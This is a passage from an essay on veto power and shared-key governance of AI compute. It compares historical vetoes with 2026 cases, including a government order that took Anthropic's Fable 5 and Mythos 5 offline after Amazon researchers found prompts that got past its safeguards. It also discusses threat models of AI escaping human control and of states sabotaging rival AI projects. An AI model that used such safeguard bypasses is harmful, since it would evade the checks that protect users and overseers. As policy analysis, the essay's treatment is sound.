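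The Parliament took the Commission to court, and in February 2026 Tamara Ćapeta, the Advocate General advising the judges, proposed that they annul the decision. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-225/24* (2026), the Commission had released the money before the required laws were in force or in use, and had not explained why it departed from its own conditions. But Ćapeta also found that the Parliament had not substantiated its claim that the Commission misused its powers. Her opinion doesn't bind the Court. It weakens the official explanation for the payment, since the reforms apparently weren't complete, but haste or poor checking could also explain an early release.

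If the €10.2 billion was a payment, it bought only part of what the EU wanted, because Hungary kept blocking the aid package for another seven weeks. During those weeks, Orbán asked for a new vote on the aid every year. This was more valuable than a single concession because it would have given Hungary repeated chances to veto the aid over the package's four years. The other leaders agreed to a yearly debate without a veto. A keyholder that asks for shorter licences may also want repeated chances to refuse.

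#### The 2026 loan

In December 2025 EU leaders agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion. Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic hadn't supported the loan, so the other 24 countries took on the whole cost, according to Meduza's *EU approves large loan to Ukraine and 20th sanctions package against Russia* (2026). The arrangement should have removed Hungary's financial objection, but the loan still needed a unanimous vote.

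In late January oil stopped flowing through the Druzhba pipeline, which carries Russian crude across Ukraine to Hungary and Slovakia. Ukraine blamed damage from a Russian strike, while Hungary and Slovakia said Ukraine was delaying the repairs. Fortune (2026) reported that in February Hungary's foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, accused Ukraine of blackmail and announced that Hungary would block EU decisions important to Ukraine until the oil flowed again. Hungary also blocked a new package of sanctions against Russia.

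Few governments link a veto to an unrelated demand so openly. António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, replied that Hungary was bound by the December agreement and was violating the EU treaties' principle of "sincere cooperation", according to Euronews (2026). The rebuke did not change the vote. Within weeks the EU was pressing Ukraine to repair the pipeline, because Hungary and Slovakia had a legal exemption that let them buy the oil. Euronews (2026) described the result in March as a veto that Brussels called unacceptable but tolerated.

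The oil started flowing again on 22 April, and EU ambassadors approved the loan and the sanctions the same day. OSW (2026), a Warsaw research institute, calls the resumed oil transit the direct reason Hungary withdrew its veto. That is probably right, but it doesn't show whether Ukraine gave way or simply finished the repairs. Ukraine's control of the pipeline was also a kind of veto, and outsiders could not easily distinguish a refusal to reopen it from unfinished repairs.

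After an election that April, a new Hungarian government under Péter Magyar took office in May. *Friends on Ukraine's Terms?* (Jarábik, 2026) reports that in June the government let the first stage of Ukraine's EU membership talks open, after securing recognition of its concerns about the rights of Ukraine's Hungarian minority. Its demand was at least related to the decision, since candidates for EU membership have to protect minorities.

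On 13 October, Hungary lifted its veto on two more groups of negotiating chapters (Euronews, *EU opens two more Ukraine accession clusters as Hungary lifts veto*, 2026) and the EU released €4.2 billion to Hungary (Euronews, *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn*, 2026). These events look very much like those of December 2023, but this time there is better evidence that Hungary had earned the money. A week earlier, three members of the European Parliament from different parties, back from Budapest, had concluded that Magyar's reforms largely met the Commission's conditions (Freund, *Ungarn erfüllt Bedingungen für Freigabe von EU-Milliarden*, 2026). The similar timing is a reason to be careful in interpreting the 2023 release as well. By 20 November, diplomats expected Hungary to drop its objections to the last two groups of chapters (Euronews, *Hungary to drop veto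 on opening full EU talks with Ukraine*, 2026).

The EU got around Hungary on some decisions. For one, Orbán left the room, which required his cooperation. For another, the other governments wanted to spend the proceeds of frozen Russian assets on military help for Ukraine, and they left Hungary out of the vote on the ground that it wasn't contributing. Hungary sued, and in September 2026 an EU court dismissed the case because it had no jurisdiction over the decision, according to Hromadske's *EU court dismisses Hungary's challenge to Russian asset proceeds for Ukraine*. The court did not rule on whether Hungary had been entitled to vote.

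Hungary used its veto much less after the election that replaced Orbán with Magyar, although the EU's unanimity rule stayed the same. Anyone who gives a friendly government a veto over AI compute has to expect that a later government will inherit it and may use it differently.

### A court without judges

One member could stop the World Trade Organization (WTO) from working. People who worry about an international keyholder usually have a different fear, that it will become too powerful and abuse its position.

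When one WTO member accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel hears the case first, and either side can then appeal to the Appellate Body. The Appellate Body has seven seats, and at least three must be filled for it to hear an appeal. The WTO adopts a panel's ruling unless every member objects, a rule known as reverse consensus, but a single member can block an appointment to the Appellate Body.

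The United States has blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body since 2017, according to St. James in *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement*. The seats emptied as members' terms ran out. The EU complained in *EU STATEMENTS MADE AT THE REGULAR DISPUTE SETTLEMENT BODY MEETING* (EEAS, 2026) that the WTO has been unable to guarantee a binding decision with a right of appeal since 11 December 2019.

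The American complaint is about the same body that the United States is blocking. The United States says that the Appellate Body invented rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and it has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. The objection could be sincere, and it has outlasted changes of president. Howse explains in *Unappealable but not Unappealing* that the Biden administration kept the block that the first Trump administration had started, and wanted the future of appeals settled in wider reform talks.

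It is harder to say what would end the refusal, and the United States benefits while it lasts. A panel's ruling can't take effect under appeal until the Appellate Body has dealt with it, and the body has no members to hear appeals. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that on 24 February 2026 the United States blocked appointments for the 95th time, and that it also appealed a panel ruling on its own clean-energy tax credits to the body it was keeping empty. This means the United States is in no hurry to end the refusal, though it doesn't prove that its legal objection is insincere.

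On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed filling the vacancies on the WTO's Appellate Body for the 102nd time, and the United States again refused, according to WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Reform talks continue, though Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) described them in October as having many ideas but little prospect of agreement. Some members have agreed to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitration instead. This works for them but can't bind the United States, which hasn't joined.

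An international agency with a key to AI chips would need officials to sign for it. If its members had to appoint those officials by consensus, a state with no key of its own could block their appointment and so withhold the agency's signature. This would stop the chips unless the other keyholders had enough signatures without the agency's, whereas vacancies on the WTO's Appellate Body favour whoever has lost a case, because the disputed tariff or subsidy stays in place.

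### One deputy and one senator

The most famous minority veto was the liberum veto of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, which let any deputy in its parliament, the Sejm, end a session by objecting. The Sejm treated all the laws from a session as one package, so the objection also cancelled those the deputies had already agreed on. The deputy Władysław Siciński set the precedent in 1652 by refusing to let a session run past its normal time. Only one Sejm passed any laws during the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763.

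Some deputies objected to defend local privileges, and others acted for a powerful noble family. Foreign governments also paid deputies to break up sessions that might have raised taxes or enlarged the army. These payments bought a freeze for governments that had no seat in the Sejm, and they were cheap because, as in any system with many vetoes, the buyer needed only one veto holder.

Suppose a law is worth 80 to the king, and stopping it is worth 30 to a foreign court, which needs to bribe only one deputy. The king can't tell which deputy the court will approach, so to be safe he has to pay every deputy 30 to refuse. With two deputies that costs 60, and the law passes. With three it costs 90, which is more than the law is worth to him, so the foreign court wins even though it cares far less about the result. The same arithmetic would apply to an AI cluster with three veto holders and a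 rival willing to pay one of them.

The Poles could get around the veto. Nobles could form a confederation, a sworn political league, and a Sejm that met under one decided by majority. Reformers did this in the 1760s, and the Sejm that abolished the veto in 1791 was also confederated. But outsiders who benefited from the veto defended it. Russia had made the Commonwealth guarantee it by treaty in 1768, and Russian troops invaded a year after it was abolished. By 1795 Prussia, Austria and Russia had divided up the whole country. It is debatable how much the veto was to blame, since the Commonwealth also had a small army, weak kings and strong neighbours.

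Senator Tommy Tuberville's veto was much weaker. The US Senate must confirm promotions of generals and admirals, and it normally approves them in large batches, which requires every senator's consent. In February 2023 the Pentagon began paying travel costs for service members who had to go to another state for an abortion. Tuberville, a Republican from Alabama, responded by withholding consent to the batches to press the Pentagon to drop the policy. The officers had no part in the policy, which NPR's report, carried by WHYY as *Sen. Tuberville drops his monthslong hold on military promotions* (2023), described as unrelated to their promotions.

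The backlog of military promotions passed 450 people at one point, according to WPR's *Sen. Tuberville drops remaining holds on senior military promotions* (2023). Tuberville's hold kept the Senate from approving officers as a group by unanimous consent, but senators could still vote on them one at a time. The Conversation's *Tuberville ends holdout on most high-ranking military nominations* describes how they did so in September and November for several top posts, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. There were far too many officers to confirm them all this way. In November a Senate committee approved a temporary rule that would have let the Senate confirm most of them together without Tuberville's consent.

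By then fellow Republicans were complaining publicly that the delay was hurting the armed forces. On 5 December Tuberville lifted his holds on all but the four-star officers, and the Senate confirmed hundreds of people within hours. The remaining holds ended later that month, and the Pentagon had conceded nothing. It dropped the travel policy in January 2025 because a new president had taken office, not because of the hold.

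### What the successful vetoes had in common

The table sets the demands beside what the holders got and what everybody else could do about it.

| Veto | Main demand | Way round it | What the holder got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey on Sweden, 2022–24 | Action against the PKK; F-16s | None | Swedish concessions and approval of the jets |
| Hungary on aid to Ukraine, 2023–24 | Frozen funds (suspected); a yearly veto | Separate payments by the other 26 states | €10.2 billion, for disputed reasons; a yearly debate |
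| Hungary on the Ukraine loan, 2026 | Russian oil | None that was quick | Oil, after about two months |
| United States on WTO judges, since 2017 | Limits on the Appellate Body | Arbitration among willing members | No agreed reform, but freedom from binding appeals |
| Polish deputies, 1652–1791 | Varied; often just to end the session | Majority voting in confederated sessions | Often the end of the session |
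| Tuberville on promotions, 2023 | End of a Pentagon policy | Individual votes | Nothing |

Veto holders got the most when others couldn't proceed without them. Sweden couldn't join NATO without Turkey's consent, and Turkey got its jets. The Senate, by contrast, could get around Tuberville by voting on officers individually. This was slower and could never have cleared the backlog, but it filled the posts where delay would have hurt most. Both cases fit the bargaining model, in which a veto holder can get less when the other side has a good fallback, even one that is worse than the normal route.

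How hard a demand was to accept also mattered. Biden already favoured selling the jets, and the EU had already exempted Druzhba oil from its sanctions. These demands were easy to meet compared with Tuberville's, which would have required the Biden administration to reverse an abortion policy it cared about and had just introduced. A keyholder is therefore more likely to succeed by asking for something the other side half wants to give than by asking it to back down publicly.

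Veto holders also differ in how much they suffer during the wait. Turkey lost little while Sweden stayed outside NATO. Tuberville's own party, which thinks of itself as the party of a strong military, had to defend the damage to the armed forces, and its senators helped end the hold. The United States even gains from the wait at the WTO, every time it appeals a ruling to a court with no judges. In the model, a holder who gains enough from refusing won't give up the veto for anything the others would offer.

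Whether the demand was related to the decision doesn't seem to have made much difference. The demand for jets was unrelated to Swedish membership, and the demand for oil was unrelated to the loan, but both succeeded. The American objection to the Appellate Body concerns the body itself, yet it hasn't produced an agreement after nine years. So a rule requiring keyholders to give relevant reasons might make their refusals more honest without shortening them.

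These findings rest on six episodes, in which the favourable conditions tended to occur together. Turkey had an irreplaceable vote, a demand that was easy to grant and plenty of patience, so we can't tell which of these led to its success.

### The vetoes nobody hears about

These cases are also a poor sample because they are famous. A veto usually becomes news when somebody carries out the threat and the dispute drags on. If the other side concedes as soon as it hears the threat, there may be nothing to report.

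This effect can be surprisingly large. In the bargaining model, a keyholder who doesn't know whether the user has 80 or 40 at stake demands 80. In 60 cases out of 100, the user pays quietly. In the other 40, the user has only 40 at stake and doesn't pay, so the chips stop. The keyholders collect 48 on average, but a historian who could study only the public shutdowns would find just the 40 who gained nothing, and might conclude that hold-ups are unprofitable.

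A list of notorious vetoes overstates how often holders refuse, because it leaves out those who could have refused and didn't. Sweden's accession to NATO is an unusual case where we can count them. Of the 30 allies, 28 ratified promptly, though some may have received favours we don't know about. If each veto holder had an independent two-in-thirty chance of holding out, a cluster with five of them would face at least one hold-out in 29% of decisions. I wouldn't put any weight on the exact figure, which comes from a single vote in the middle of a war, but a small risk per holder adds up when every signature is essential.

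Senator Tuberville's hold came close to never being noticed. According to a chronology from his office, *Tuberville Again Rebuffs DoD, Senate Democrats Over Taxpayer-Funded Abortion Policy*, he warned Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin about the hold in December 2022, two months before the Pentagon introduced the travel policy. If Austin had quietly shelved the policy that winter, the threat would have worked completely, and there would have been no backlog of officers to report.

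## Has control over AI compute already been used as leverage?

No system of shared keys governs frontier compute, but some parties in the AI industry can already cut others off. In most cases a single party holds this power, such as a government department, a landlord or an investor.

The cases differ in what the party with control can cut off. Chip access lets a company run any software on a set of processors, while model access lets it use one trained system. When the US government acted against two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, Anthropic kept using its chips to serve its other models. SpaceX's lease of data centres to Anthropic and American export licences for Nvidia's products both concern chip access. Microsoft's veto over OpenAI's restructuring concerned the company's legal form, but the settlement included both model rights and cloud contracts.

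### The order against Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards to block that ability. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organisations that defend software. Amazon researchers then found prompts that got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. At 1 p.m. on 12 June, the US government phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived soon after 5 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. the models were offline everywhere.

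The letter required a licence before any foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff, could use the models, whether abroad or in the United States. It didn't require a worldwide shutdown, but Anthropic switched the models off for everybody because, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time.

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tell one company that a particular export now needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep goods away from military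 intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm knew of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

It is doubtful that using a model counts as an export. BIS said in three opinions published between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user receives only the model's answers, never its code or its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers. But the export rules don't count giving compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled person could reconstruct the source code from it. A legal-software company sued over the order on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer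 Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* notes. The order had lasted 18 days, too short for that case to settle the question.

#### Who raised the alarm

The warning came from Amazon. According to GeekWire, The Information first reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had spoken to senior officials, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he had told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the findings. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) dates the conversation to 11 June. Its sources say Jassy mentioned the problem on a call about something else, and that White House officials encouraged him to tell Bessent. But a source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). It is therefore unclear whether Amazon or the government approached the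 other first, but Anthropic later confirmed that the report came from Amazon researchers.

Axios found that at least five other companies, which it didn't name, had also called officials. Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, so it had little obvious reason to sabotage the company. Its call may only have hastened the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

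#### The two sides' arguments

The government's case began with Anthropic's own warnings that models of this class were too dangerous for general release, so a gap in Fable's safeguards mattered more than a gap in a weaker model's. An official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached the same level. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had acted reluctantly after he refused. Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon's separate contract dispute with the company.

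Officials had also lost some trust in how Anthropic chose its users. They had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. Semafor reported a suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had already used the Fable bypass, but the evidence is not public. Anthropic said officials had never raised Chinese access with it.

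Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic later reported that many weaker models could find the same flaws. The Amazon report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could reproduce it. The company argued that recalling a product over a problem this small would halt new releases across the industry. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts.

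Anthropic had an obvious interest in the results of its own tests. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, also thought the government's response was far out of proportion. The government has published no technical evidence to support its side. But even if Anthropic was right about this bypass, officials could reasonably worry about the next one, since Anthropic said perfect safeguards probably weren't possible.

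#### What ended it

On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement, but only for Mythos 5. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first, which makes sense if the worry was about who would use it.

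Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models, report serious jailbreaks quickly, set up joint research teams and provide a "significant" amount of compute for government testing. Some of this continued earlier work. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter listed three broader commitments: to detect and address security risks, to cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity.

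The main aim seems to have been safety. The classifier dealt with the stated risk, nobody has reported a payment, and the published commitments include nothing about the Pentagon's contract terms. But the promises about future models cover much more than one bypass, and Anthropic made them when delay was very damaging, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and its rivals were still releasing models. Its customers had a fairly good fallback, because older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available. The government lost much less by waiting, though some European politicians took the shutdown as a reason to stop depending on American AI.

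The government also kept its veto. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by lawyers who had represented the customer that sued, points out that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. His letter set no criteria for doing so and gave no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Other companies had reason to take note. In late June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners because the government asked it to, without any order. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, but outsiders could not distinguish that from a concession made under an unspoken threat.

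### Renting chips from a rival

Anthropic depends on a competitor for some of its chips. In May 2026 Amodei said that the company had planned for tenfold growth but was seeing 80-fold growth at an annual rate, which had caused "difficulties with compute", according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, from Elon Musk's SpaceX, which also owns the company behind the Grok models. Musk had called Anthropic "evil" three months earlier.

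The deal soon grew to include capacity at a second site. According to SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either party could leave on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total, but either party could end the deal before Anthropic had paid that much.

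Musk also wrote on X that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity". The press release did not mention this condition, and Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*, could not establish whether the contract included it. Willison assumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm. The condition may not matter much, because the 90-day clause lets SpaceX leave without giving a reason.

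According to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic's $45B AI Compute Deal*, Musk said on 28 May that SpaceX might take the chips back if capacity became "super tight", a reason unrelated to safety. Gizmodo quotes him as saying that SpaceX had asked for the short lease term. Needing the chips for its own models would give SpaceX an ordinary business reason to end the lease, but ending it would also hurt a competitor. Anthropic would find it hard to tell which motive mattered more.

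There is no public sign that SpaceX has tried to use this power. When somebody on X suggested in July that Musk could kill Anthropic by cutting off its compute, he replied by conceding that the rival had beaten him, according to Miami Herald's *Elon Musk says he was wrong about Anthropic*. The two companies then expanded the deal. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reported that Anthropic's share filings put its planned spending at up to $120.5 billion. The monthly bill was due to reach about $3.1 billion in December.

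The new terms also made a sudden exit harder. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared the two companies' filings in a newsletter article, *Anthropic and SpaceX*, and found that the 90-day clause remained but that neither side could give notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other. This moved the earliest possible exit from early November 2026, under the June terms, to April 2027. On 12 November, after reports that Anthropic might stop renting in mid-2027, Musk said that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026), a Chinese news report.

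Money probably explains much of this restraint. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was the unnamed customer that provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, or about $5 billion. In the bargaining model, a holder that loses from its own refusal can extract less. SpaceX's lawyers told the securities regulator in June that other customers would easily take up the capacity. If so, the loss would be small. But Anthropic's bill is now about two and a half times as large, and replacing such a large customer could take a while. SpaceX also might not be able to use all the chips well itself. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 after technical trouble connecting it to its other data centres.

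The larger bill isn't evidence of a hold-up, because Anthropic is also getting more chips. Better evidence would be a price per chip that rose much faster than other suppliers' prices, but the published terms don't allow that comparison. If SpaceX did give notice, Anthropic would have three months to move its work to other suppliers, compared with the 90 minutes it had under the June order.

### American chip licences

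The US government has sold its consent to chip exports. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that selling the H20 chip to China would require a licence, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China, reducing its performance to comply with earlier export limits. Few customers elsewhere wanted the weakened chip, so Nvidia depended on sales to China and took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments.

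The administration reversed its decision in July. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from sales of the H20 and a similar AMD chip in China. President Trump said he had asked for 20% and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, had bargained him down. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for 25%.

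A payment to the US Treasury doesn't make a chip any less useful in a supercomputer. Officials wanted Chinese developers to stay dependent on American technology, and Lutnick linked the July reversal to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. These are reasons to grant the licences, but they don't explain the fee. Either officials sold permission for something they still thought dangerous, or they committed a hold-up by charging for permission they no longer had a reason to withhold.

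The fee was smaller than the equal-split formula would give. Suppose that for every $100 of H20 sales, Nvidia could have avoided $40 of costs by not selling. Then $60 was at stake, and a single veto holder would expect half, or $30. The government accepted $15 and, by Trump's account, had asked for only $20. It may have accepted less because it wanted the sales to go ahead, for the reasons its officials gave, and so had something to lose by refusing.

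The US government's price for allowing H20 sales to China was 15% of the revenue, but it could not collect much because China also had a veto over the trade. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold very few.

#### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies could still get around the chip controls by renting computing power abroad, but a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limits this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles), or roughly 760 Nvidia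 H100 chips. The rule also extends licence requirements for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". BIS can't use export controls to switch off chips that are already running in Malaysia, but it can threaten to block the owner's next delivery. This threat works much better on a company that needs new chips every year than on one that already has all it needs. An operating licence built into the chips would remove that difference.

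BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from evading existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The demand is therefore related to the stated risk, and the rule sets no fee. But it covers Chinese companies that design medicines as well as those that design missiles. If BIS refuses every application, the rule will act as a freeze on the medicine companies. If BIS starts granting licences in return for trade concessions, the rule will work more like the H20 fee. The first licensing decisions will be better evidence of the rule's aim than its text.

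### What Microsoft got for its consent

OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 gave Microsoft a valuable veto. OpenAI, which had started as a nonprofit, wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that can raise money in the usual way but has a stated social purpose. It needed approval from Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion. OpenAI was also short of time, because the Japanese investor SoftBank could have cut a $40 billion funding round to $20 billion if the change wasn't complete by the end of the year.

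The talks took months and were sometimes hostile. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour. The companies announced a settlement on 28 October. Microsoft received about 27% of the new company, worth roughly $135 billion, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft also kept the right to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any built after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can. Under the old terms, OpenAI's board could end those rights by declaring that the company had reached AGI.

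OpenAI got its new structure, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts. OpenAI could also now develop some products with other companies and release some models for anyone to download. Microsoft already had a large claim on OpenAI's profits, so its $135 billion stake wasn't all payment for its approval. The final terms don't show how much extra the veto was worth.

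Microsoft wanted better commercial terms and didn't base its position on any safety risk. It had little reason to want a freeze because it owned a large part of OpenAI, which a freeze would damage. Without a deal, OpenAI could have carried on under the old structure, but with less money.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could also have challenged the restructuring, since they supervise charities in their states. Before agreeing not to object, they obtained commitments that the nonprofit would keep control and that its safety committee could stop the release of a model. Because Microsoft and the attorneys general wanted very different things, OpenAI could satisfy Microsoft with contracts and the attorneys general with safety commitments, without having to give one side less to satisfy the other.

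### From one holder to several

| Case | What the holder could cut off | Whose consent | Was the demand related to a stated risk? | Fallback | Apparent aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Access to two models | Commerce Department | Mostly | Older models | Safety, plus lasting oversight |
| Colossus lease | Chips in use | SpaceX | No known demand | Other suppliers, after 90 days' notice | Not used |
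| Revenue shares, 2025 | Chip exports | US government | No | Other markets, though few for the H20 | Payment |
| November 2026 rule | Future chip exports | Commerce Department | Yes | Chips already installed | Security, possibly a freeze for some users |
| OpenAI restructuring, 2025 | A change of legal form | Microsoft; two attorneys general | Microsoft's no; the attorneys general's yes | The old structure, with less money | Commercial terms; safety commitments |

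The US government's and Microsoft's demands show that those with control over AI companies and chips do use it to bargain, though the Colossus lease shows that they don't always. None of these cases provides direct evidence about threshold rules, because nobody else's consent could have replaced a holder's. Even in OpenAI's case, where several parties held vetoes, Delaware could not have approved the deal on Microsoft's behalf.

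Suppose that Fable 5 had run on chips whose licences needed signatures from two of three parties: the United States, the European Union and an international agency. To stop the chips, the US government would have had to persuade one of the other two to withhold its signature, and that party would probably have wanted to see the Amazon report and test it. This would have prevented an unnecessary shutdown if Anthropic was right about the bypass, but left a dangerous model online for longer if the government was right.

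The two American cases from 2026 also suggest that keys at three American agencies might amount to one key in practice. Lutnick signed the June letter, but Bessent, at the Treasury, was leading the administration's response to Mythos. BIS issued the November rule, but according to its own press release the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. Companies under American law could have the same problem if the government can tell them by letter how to vote.

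Shared keys would not have taken away Lutnick's power to send such a letter either. Anthropic complied because ignoring it risked civil and criminal penalties, which would apply whether or not the keys allowed the chips to run. A government that joins a shared-key scheme but keeps its export controls could still use them to stop a cluster alone, because the threshold only limits the use of keys. To remove that veto, the government would have to agree to limit its use of export controls too.

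## When is a refusal a legitimate check rather than hold-up?

Some people who propose shared keys want keyholders to be able to do harm by refusing. They think a state that has fallen behind in AI needs a way to influence the leader without attacking it, and that a veto would provide one. If they are right, a good scheme should leave keyholders some leverage, and somebody has to decide which demands a keyholder may fairly make.

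### Leverage on purpose

Onni Aarne and James Petrie argue for a mutual veto in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They worry that AI progress could accelerate itself until nobody can catch the leader, and that a militarily strong state might attack while it still has the advantage. A veto would let that state bargain instead of attacking. One version would cover most of a bloc's AI compute. A narrower one would cover only frontier training runs and large new deployments of existing models. The narrower veto would not affect a hospital's AI for reading scans, but they expect it to be harder to build.

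They go further under the heading "Embracing Veto Power". In their basic design, the chips' rules expire every few months, and every approving state has to sign the next set. A fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, can extend the old rules, so that one state can't shut down the whole industry by refusing to sign. But they also consider leaving out this safeguard and accepting the veto, because AI development could have consequences for all of humanity, perhaps fatal ones, and the veto would ensure that it continued only with the consent of every major stakeholder.

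The argument from consent is stronger for training a system that might escape human control, which puts people in every country at risk, than for using AI to read a medical scan, which endangers almost nobody abroad. Aarne and Petrie therefore think the veto would be more workable if research chips and deployment chips followed different rules. Their "major stakeholders" are mostly powerful states, so most of the people at risk would have no veto. A refusal can also harm people who didn't consent to it, such as patients waiting for a cure that it delays.

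In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage a rival's AI project if they believe it is about to give the rival overwhelming power. Such sabotage requires no keys and might escalate from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) and want states to use the threat to obtain inspections and eventually arrangements such as joint off-switches. Aarne and Petrie describe their mutual veto as a less explosive variant of MAIM.

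A holder that refuses to sign by mistake can sign the next day, but sabotage or a missile strike is harder to undo. A rival also needs only to believe that a project is dangerous to attack it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that under MAIM, if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack, a missile strike would be the only remaining threat, which would make the situation dangerously unstable. The paper also doubts that deterrence could do more than slow AI down.

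States don't threaten sabotage over small things because of the losses they would suffer from carrying it out. Suppose an attacker would lose 50 through retaliation and reduced trade. Its threat is believable only if stopping the project is worth more than 50 to it. A keyholder may lose almost nothing by withholding a signature, so it can credibly threaten to do so over something worth 5. For example, a government might well delay a licence over a steel tariff, but it would not bomb a data centre over one.

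Critics from the research organisation RAND have called the sabotage threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that threatening to stop it is self-defence. This is a reasonable defence of blocking projects that are such bids. Their main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable uses of AI. A licence covering a whole cluster doesn't distinguish between them, so a keyholder could obtain a veto by citing the risk of recursion and then use it against the hospital.

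### Why the leader might say no

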